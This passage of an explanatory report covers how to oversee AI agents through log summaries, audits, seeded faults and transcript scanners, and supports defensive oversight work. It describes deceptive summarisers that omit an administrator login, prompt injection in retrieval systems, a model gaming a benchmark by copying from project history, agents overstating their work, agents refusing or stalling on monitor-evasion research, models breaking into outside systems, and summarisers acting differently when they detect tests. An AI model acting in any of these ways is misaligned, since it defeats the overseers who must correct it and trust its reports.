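Wolf and colleagues then tried four defences on the severe case. Several use *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts have similar numbers. A program can use these to sort reports into clusters.

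| Defence | What happens to the reports | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | The aggregator merges all three | 44% |
| Cluster & Prompt | The aggregator sees all three and how they cluster | 55% |
| Dropout & Vote | The aggregator answers from different subsets, and the majority answer wins | 61% |
| Dropout & Cluster | The aggregator answers from different subsets, then merges the larger cluster of answers | 80% |
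| Cluster & Filter | The aggregator merges only the larger cluster of reports | 82% |

The two best defences recovered most of the lost accuracy, and all of it on AlpacaEval. Both discard the minority, which in these tests was usually the deceptive model. In log review, however, the minority could be the only model that detected the administrator login. Cluster & Filter always sorts the reports into two clusters, so it will discard one of three different reports even if all three are honest.

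The truthful models in this experiment also had the correct answer, so their reports were likely to agree. If honest summarisers each read a different part of a log, their reports would agree less, and a deceptive summariser would be harder to identify by clustering.

### Reading each document alone

A company can get firmer guarantees by controlling what each model reads before combining their results. Researchers developed this approach for *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a program searches for relevant documents and a language model uses them to answer a question. Ordinarily, the model reads all the documents together, so an instruction hidden in one can change how it treats the others.

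Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced a defence called RobustRAG, which isolates the documents first and then aggregates the answers:

1. The model answers the question from each document separately, or replies "I don't know". The system ignores these "I don't know" replies.
2. A program extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. Repeating a word within an answer doesn't raise the count.
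3. The program discards keywords that appear in too few answers.
4. The model writes a final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the documents again.

This works like a k-of-n rule for words. For short answers, a keyword had to appear in at least two of ten answers. One corrupted document can add only one to any keyword's count, so the rule removes a false claim that appears nowhere else.

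The design also makes it possible to calculate a *certificate*, a proven lower limit on the quality of an answer when an attacker controls up to a certain number of documents. The simplest case is a multiple-choice question decided by majority vote. Suppose one of ten documents is corrupted, and seven of the nine clean ones lead to answer A and two to answer B. Whatever the corrupted document contains, B gets at most three votes, so A wins. In general, the result is safe if the winner's lead among the clean documents is larger than the number of corrupted ones.

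For keywords, the calculation has more steps. If all nine clean documents produce an answer, a keyword always survives if it appears in at least two of these answers and never survives if it appears in none. The attacker can affect only the keywords that appear in exactly one answer, by choosing whether to add a second mention. A program therefore goes through every combination of these keywords, has the model write the final answer for each and records the worst one. If even the worst answer is correct, nothing in the corrupted document can make the system answer that question wrongly. When more than 15 keywords appear in exactly one answer, there are too many combinations to check, and Xiang and colleagues count the question as not certified.

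With one corrupted document out of ten, RobustRAG's certified accuracy using Mistral-7B was 71% on multiple-choice questions about the news, but only 38% on short-answer questions. Actual attacks were much less successful than the worst case. Under prompt injection, RobustRAG still answered 72% of the short-answer questions correctly, compared with 5% for an undefended system. Without an attack, the two systems were about equally accurate. If an attacker controls five of the ten documents, RobustRAG can't certify any answers, because useful clean documents can no longer outnumber the corrupted ones.

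Calculating a certificate requires clean documents and the correct answer. An overseer can therefore use certificates to assess how robust a design is on test questions, but not to check whether this week's report is correct. A company could calculate certificates on old logs that it has checked thoroughly, but it would still have to assume that new logs are similar.

### Selecting documents that agree

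Reducing answers to keywords discards much of the detail that a longer report needs. Xiang and colleagues also tried combining the answers one word at a time. The model reads each document separately, and at each step the program adds up the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. One document can change a word's total by at most 1. If no word has a clear lead, the program uses the word the model would choose without any documents. This fallback can be acceptable in a biography of a well-known person, but in a log summary it would fill gaps with plausible text that has no basis in the record.

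*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps the detail by using isolation only to decide which documents to trust. The language model again answers from each document separately, and a smaller model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions. A program finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, breaking ties in favour of documents that the search engine ranked highly. The language model then writes its final answer from the full text of the documents in that set.

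The difference is clearest for biographies. The table shows the scores out of 100 that a language model gave to biographies GPT-4o-mini wrote from ten documents. The comparison method is RobustRAG's keyword version.

| System | No attack | Attack in top-ranked document | Attack in bottom-ranked document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
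| ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

Shen and colleagues prove that if at most a fifth of the documents are corrupted and the contradiction checker is accurate enough, the chance of selecting a corrupted document shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. With a perfect checker, the method would select exactly the clean documents as long as they were a majority.

These guarantees are weaker in practice than they sound. A version for larger collections draws random samples of documents, favouring highly ranked ones. When the top-ranked document was corrupted, it was selected for 61% of questions. An attack adapted to the defence raised this to 72%, although the accuracy of the final answers did not fall. The model reads the selected documents in full, so an instruction in a corrupted one can still influence it, whereas in RobustRAG only keywords reach the final step.

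Ranking could also help in log review. Where there is no search engine, Shen and colleagues suggest using other signs of reliability. For an agent's log, the pipeline could rank entries written by the logging software above the agent's own statements.

A more recent design, *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to a median for text. It uses embeddings to represent every possible combination of a few documents as a point. It then looks for the smallest ball that is centred on one of these points and contains more than half of them, and uses the documents at its centre. In one test with a fifth of the documents corrupted, the system answered 71% of questions correctly and gave the attackers' intended answer only 1% of the time.

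The method requires most combinations to be clean, meaning they contain no corrupted documents. Ten documents form 45 pairs. If two documents are corrupted, 28 pairs are still clean, a majority, but if three are corrupted, only 21 are. With groups of three, the method can tolerate only one corrupted document among the ten. Larger groups let the system consider more documents together but lower its breakdown point.

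Tan and colleagues also prove a limit on how far corrupted documents can move the selected embedding, but this doesn't necessarily limit the change in meaning. "The agent logged in with approval" and "the agent logged in without approval" may have similar embeddings, although the difference matters a great deal to an overseer.

### What isolation loses

A model that reads each document alone can't detect a pattern that appears only across documents, such as an agent reading 60 customer rows a night for 300 nights. Reading documents in small groups helps only if the related ones are in the same group, and it makes the system less robust. If ten documents are split into four groups of up to three, one corrupted document can spoil a quarter of the answers instead of a tenth.

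Xiang and colleagues leave questions that need several documents to future work, but suggest breaking them into simpler ones. For the customer data, that means asking how many rows the agent read each night, so that a program can keep a running total.

A deeper problem with using these designs on logs is that they rely on many documents containing the same fact, as thousands of web pages do for the height of a mountain. A serious event usually appears in only one session's log. If RobustRAG treated each session as a document and required two mentions, it would delete the administrator login even without an attack. ReliabilityRAG could do the same. If the question were whether the agent had misused its access, 999 sessions might yield "no" and one "yes", and the largest set of answers without contradictions would exclude the "yes".

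The pipeline should therefore count agreement among several summarisers that have read the same session, never across sessions. With seven summarisers, it could keep any finding that at least three of them report, and the weekly briefing could include the findings kept from every session. If one session's log contains a malicious instruction, all seven summarisers will read it and may obey it, so the vote gives little protection for that session, but the damage doesn't spread to the others.

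### Keeping the dissent

Any rule with *k* above 1 will sometimes reject a correct alarm. The pipeline can limit the damage by recording rejected findings as *minority reports*, separate from the main report, much as courts publish dissenting opinions. Shen and colleagues suggest a version of this as future work for questions with several valid answers, in which the system would detect competing groups of consistent documents and summarise each group's view.

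The potential gain is large. In the example with seven monitors, a majority rule misses 8.1% of harmful sessions, though at least one honest monitor raises an alarm in almost all of these. However, at least one honest monitor also raises an alarm on 4.9% of harmless sessions, and the two faulty monitors could add any number of false reports.

A quota would prevent the faulty monitors from flooding the list. If each of the seven monitors could submit ten minority reports a week, reviewers would have at most 70 to check, and at most 20 of those would come from the two faulty monitors. The honest monitors would have to choose their ten most serious findings, so some correct alarms would still go unread.

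Each minority report should cite the log lines that support it, and whoever judges the disagreement needs access to the log. In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, telling the aggregator which reports disagreed raised accuracy only from 44% to 55%, probably in part because it couldn't check the passage to see which side was right.

An ordinary program should also compile the list, so that no dissenting report gets lost in merging. The company could then record how often each monitor's minority reports turn out to be correct, and give more places to monitors with better records. An attacker could exploit this by building a good record on unimportant cases, so every monitor should keep at least a few places and none should get most of them.

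## Whether people can catch a bad summary

Every design described so far ends with a person who reads a report and decides whether to act. If people could reliably recognise a bad summary, the earlier components would not need to be nearly as good. Otherwise, a person at the end may only make the pipeline look safer than it is. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can create an "illusion of human control", in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. They judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which is a stricter test than whether somebody signed off on the report.

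### What reviewers missed

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people check an AI agent's work, with 12 participants in each. All worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft program in which an agent carries out tasks in a web browser. The program displays a *trace* next to the agent's answer, which lists the agent's steps, summarises groups of steps and includes screenshots.

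In the first study, each participant ran three tasks at once and reviewed the results. Adding a pizza to an online basket went wrong in one of nine completed attempts, and listing all the tuna appetisers on a recipe website went wrong in five of ten. Calculating how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes went wrong in ten of twelve.

The errors participants missed were often small but changed the result. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and used an estimate. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three got the correct answer. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items as added and the participant believed it, although only two were in the basket.

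Several participants looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the trace only if something in the answer seemed wrong. That saves time, but readers usually have no reason to suspect an omission. Even when participants noticed a problem, they didn't always investigate. One participant noticed that the agent had not used the aquarium's official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

The second study tested three shorter displays, with the full trace still available. Participants judged finished tasks, two thirds of which had wrong answers.

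| Display | Content | Wrong answers recognised | Average time per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart | The agent's main steps | 39% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A short text linked to screenshots | 52% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | The task's requirements and the agent's assumptions | 65% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display had its own set of tasks, so part of the difference may come from the tasks. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, and the detection rate was lowest for the flowchart, which shows the process most prominently. A summary that describes sensible steps can therefore reassure a reader even if the agent carried out one of them badly.

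### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that links the list of requirements and assumptions to the full trace. It marks each requirement with a green tick if the agent met it, a red cross if the agent contradicted it, or a yellow question mark if its status is unknown. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with a version of the old one. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the study's published averages.

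| | Old interface | New interface |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgements, out of 48 | 35 | 37 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 24 | 11 | 11 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface didn't help participants catch any more wrong answers. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% only because participants rejected two correct answers with the old interface and none with the new one.

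Participants recognised wrong answers faster, but with so few people this could be chance. Of these effects, only the rise in confidence among those who accepted a wrong answer has a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, and it does so narrowly (0.01 to 1.88, on a scale where 0.8 counts as large).

The green ticks may explain the extra confidence. The researchers filled in the list by hand from the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green tick. A summariser that relies on an agent's closing note would make the same mistake.

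Log review is harder than this test in some ways. Many participants redid the task themselves in a browser, which an overseer can't do for 10,000 sessions. Serious faults are also much rarer in logs, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe et al., 2005), people searched cluttered images for certain objects. They missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. But a trained overseer who uses the same interface every day may do better than someone who has just learned it.

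### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output more than its reliability justifies and to neglect other evidence. It can make people act on a false alarm, or do nothing about a real problem because the system raised no alarm. In log review, the second error is more dangerous because nobody has a reason to revisit the case.

People who know the technology well also take shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 12 of whom used coding agents every day. The developers controlled their agents in many ways, from setting limits in advance to reviewing the finished code, but they aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. One shortcut was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

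In the example of the agent that sped up a sales report, all three faulty summaries mention that the 215 tests passed. A developer who relied on the tests would probably have approved the work each time, even when the summary left out the administrator login. The interviews don't measure how often such shortcuts cause harm, and most of the developers interviewed worked at the same company as the researchers.

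Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Gaube and colleagues describe this oversight as a way to reduce risks that technical safeguards can't eliminate. Among other things, providers must enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the oversight requirement until 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

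Article 14 calls for overseers to be aware of automation bias but doesn't require evidence that they resist it. Awareness may not be enough. One participant in the third user study admitted to being able to switch off their brain when using such systems. A company has to test its overseers to know whether they catch faults.

### Scores that looked normal

Overseers may rely on scores as well as summaries. When the Claude agents in Anthropic's experiment stopped looking for new techniques, nobody noticed for three days, and the automated scores stayed normal, according to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*. The first agent had recognised the work as legitimate safety research but objected to making data that could get past monitors, so it only refined existing methods.

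Only the commentary describes the scores this way. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), says the agents refused the task altogether, which should have shown in the scores.

If the commentary is right, the scores measured the quality of each dataset, but the researchers also needed to know whether the agents were still trying anything new. A simple count of new techniques per day might have exposed the problem sooner, but someone would have had to think of that measure beforehand.

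### Random audits

Some checks depend much less on a reader becoming suspicious. The simplest is a random audit of the raw records. If a fraction *p* of the records contain a certain fault, the chance that a sample of *n* records includes at least one of them is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance, *n* has to be about 3/p. The last column of the table assumes ten minutes per record.

| Share of records with the fault | Records to read for a 95% chance | Reading time |
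| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | about 300 | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | 500 hours |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | 5,000 hours |

The number of records an audit needs hardly depends on the size of the collection, unless the sample is a large part of it. Three hundred records are enough to find a fault that affects 1% of sessions, whether there are 100,000 sessions or ten million, so audits can protect against common faults with little work. Auditing for a fault that affects one record in 10,000 would take one person two and a half years.

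A lot of harm can also go undetected when an audit finds no faults. If an auditor reads 300 records and none are faulty, the true share of faulty records is probably below 1%. In a collection of a million sessions, that could still mean almost 10,000 faulty records.

These numbers assume that the auditor recognises every fault. If the auditor caught only 13 out of 24, as the participants in the third user study did with wrong answers, the audit would need about 550 records instead of 300. Reading the record before the summary should help. The auditor can list the serious events in the log and then check whether the summary includes them, so the summary can't influence what the auditor looks for.

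An audit can also concentrate on records where faults are more likely. Suppose a fault occurs in 0.1% of all sessions, and only in sessions where the agent had administrator rights, which make up 5% of the total. Then 2% of the administrator sessions have the fault, and reading about 150 of their records will probably turn up at least one case. But if the company is wrong about where the fault occurs, an audit of only that group will miss it, so part of the sample should always come from the whole collection.

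### Why reading the cited records is not enough

Checking only the records that a report cites can't reveal what it omits from the others, though the check can feel like an audit. Suppose a report on 300 sessions cites 12 of them and describes each one correctly, but omits an administrator login in one of the other 288. An overseer who reads only the 12 cited sessions will find no errors and won't learn about the login.

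Suppose the login had never happened and everything else was the same. The overseer would receive the same report, open the same 12 records and reach the same result. So the overseer can't use this check to tell a complete report from one that omits the login, however carefully they read. One participant in the user studies made a similar complaint about citations: "We can only validate by the path they go through."

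Twelve sessions chosen at random would have only a 4% chance of including the login, but the chance grows with every extra record.

### Seeded faults as a standing test

For rare events, planting examples is more efficient than waiting for a random sample to include one. A tester might copy a real log, add an administrator login and place the copy among the week's sessions, keeping a list of planted logs where the summariser can't read it. If the login appears in the session summary but not in the weekly briefing, the tester knows that the merging step lost it. Somebody has to tell the overseers that the event was a test before they act on it.

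A company can run such a test continuously. One planted fault is enough to reveal that a component has stopped completely. The classifiers for Anthropic's feedback contractors were off for eleven months, but planting one violation a day would probably have revealed this on the first day.

A gradual decline takes more planted faults to detect. Suppose a company plants ten faults a week, the pipeline normally reports 90% of them, and the company investigates whenever the pipeline reports six or fewer. Chance alone would trigger an investigation in about 1% of weeks. If the pipeline's reporting rate fell to 50%, there would be an 83% chance of an investigation in the first week.

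Software testers have long used planted errors to estimate how many real ones remain, and the same calculation works for logs. If a pipeline reports 40 of 50 planted faults, it catches 80% of them. If it also reports eight real faults, there were probably about ten, so it missed about two. This estimate is only valid if the real faults are as easy to detect as the planted ones, and it is very rough with numbers this small.

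Planted faults can test the reader too. A tester could remove the mention of the administrator login from an accurate summary, give the overseer access to the log as usual and see whether they notice. Airports do something similar with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. This measures how well screeners perform and also shows them weapons more often, which may help them stay alert.

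### When the summariser recognises the test

The results of a seeded test are misleading if the summariser can tell planted faults from real ones. Suppose it reports 95% of serious events when it recognises a test, but only 60% otherwise. If it recognises 80% of the planted faults, the measured detection rate is

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88.

The company would believe that its pipeline catches 88% of serious events when it catches only 60%. This could happen even without deception by the summariser. Planted faults may be more obvious than real ones because the people who write them want to be sure that they count as serious.

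Test designers can give a test away by accident. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests. Researchers discovered only later that its error messages could contain a folder name with the word "benchmark", which revealed to the agent that it was being tested.

A tester can look for such clues by having another model try to pick out the planted logs from a mixture of planted and real ones. If it does clearly better than chance, the planted logs need more work. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence that the logs contain no clues, because the summariser may detect some that the other model misses.

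Real incidents discovered in another way, such as through a customer's complaint, avoid the problem because nobody wrote them as a test, but there are usually too few to measure a detection rate precisely.

### Showing behaviour without a verdict

Even with audits and seeded faults, the overseer still relies on the summariser's judgement of what matters. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) developed *Hodoscope*, a tool that gives people an overview of what agents did without labelling any of it as harmful. They built it because monitors tend to look for known kinds of misbehaviour. In one case, an agent looked up the solution to a coding task in the project's history, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged this "a routine investigation step". The model identified the problem only after the researchers gave it a report describing the issue.

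Hodoscope compares at least two groups of transcripts, such as those of two models on the same test. It works in five steps:

1. A program splits each transcript into single actions.
2. A language model describes each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for the likely reason, leaving out details of the particular project.
3. Another model turns the descriptions into embeddings, and a program uses these to place the actions on a map, with similar actions close together.
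4. The program colours the areas where one group has more actions than the others.
5. A person clicks on points in these areas, reads the original actions and decides whether they are a problem.

The researchers used the tool on Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite code that the testers have removed from a project. The map showed an unusual cluster of actions by MiniMax-M2.5, which had been copying the original code from the project's history. The testers had left that history in place by mistake. After they fixed this, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 percentage points each.

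Hodoscope can also produce a list of actions for a reviewer to read in order. The next table gives the average position in that list of the first clear misbehaviour. ImpossibleBench consists of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, while SWE-bench asks the agent to fix known software problems.

| Test | Hodoscope's order | Random order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commit0 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 91 |
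| SWE-bench | 3 | 29 |

This reduces reading 6- to 23-fold. The figure measures how soon a bad action appears in the list, not whether a reviewer would recognise it. The researchers reviewed the case studies themselves, and each took them less than ten minutes and at most 12 actions.

Hodoscope still depends on a summariser, which could misdescribe an action and so put it in the wrong place on the map. Replacing the models with older, weaker ones made little difference, which suggests that the tool tolerates ordinary errors. Zhong and colleagues did not test it with a summariser that deliberately hides things.

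Hodoscope is weakest at finding misbehaviour that is very rare or equally common in every group. If every model copies the solution equally often, no area of the map stands out. A single administrator login among 10,000 sessions may not form a visible cluster either. Hodoscope is therefore better at revealing repeated behaviour that nobody thought to look for than at catching a single serious event.

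A company can add what it discovers to the instructions of its ordinary monitors, but this doesn't always help. The researchers gave several monitors six examples of cheating from ImpossibleBench and set each to flag 5% of honest runs. The share of cheating caught rose from 36% to 44% for GPT-4.1 but fell from 86% to 58% for the stronger GPT-5.4-mini. The examples may have led the stronger model to look too narrowly for the same tricks.

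### Checking automated scanners against people

Once a company knows what to look for, it can build a *scanner*, an automated method for finding a pattern in logs. The scanner may be a simple word search or a language model with detailed instructions. Dubois and colleagues explain how to build one and check whether it works, using Inspect Scout, an open-source program for searching transcripts. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

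Their example comes from a cybersecurity test in which the models did worse than expected. In some transcripts, the models seemed to be refusing to do the work, so the researchers searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous". The search missed refusals that used different words. They then asked a language model to sort the transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal, including one for models that avoided the task without openly refusing. In early trials, the language model sometimes continued the cybersecurity task instead of assessing the transcript, and the researchers had to clarify its instructions.

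To validate a scanner, people label a sample of transcripts, ideally without seeing the scanner's labels, and then compare their labels with the scanner's. Several people should label anything that requires judgement, because they will often disagree. The sample should include every category and the cases where the scanner's confidence was low. Dubois and colleagues recommend repeating this validation whenever the model behind the scanner changes.

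The sample must also include sessions that the scanner didn't flag. Suppose a scanner flags 200 of 10,000 sessions, and people confirm that 150 of these are harmful. Its precision is 75%, but its recall is unknown. People then read 300 random sessions from the other 9,800 and find three harmful ones. This 1% rate suggests that the scanner missed about 98 harmful sessions and caught about 60% of the total.

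This estimate is uncertain because it rests on three cases. The 95% confidence interval for recall is 35% to 88%. Even if people had found no harmful sessions among the 300, recall could be as low as 60%. A company that checks only the flagged sessions would report 75% precision and would not know how many harmful sessions it had missed.

### The incident that the first search missed

When Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, Casar's office asked whether there had been other incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had relied on AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the set in August while collecting records for METR, and found a fourth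 incident in it, from January 2026.

The missing set was apparently not among the 141,000 transcripts. If so, neither a random audit of those transcripts nor a better scanner would have found the incident. An auditor first has to check that the collection is complete, for example by comparing it with a separate list of every test the company ran.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The search found all four known incidents and no others as serious.

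Checking whether the search finds the four known incidents again is much like testing it with seeded faults, but the sample is small. A search that catches only 47% of such incidents would find all four about 5% of the time. The test was also easier than a real one, because Anthropic already knew about the incidents when it designed the search.

If people read a random sample of 300 of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first scan set aside and found no incidents, they could conclude only that fewer than about 1% contain one, which could still mean nearly 4.7 million transcripts. They could estimate how many real break-ins the search might have missed much better by planting 300 realistic ones and counting how many it finds.
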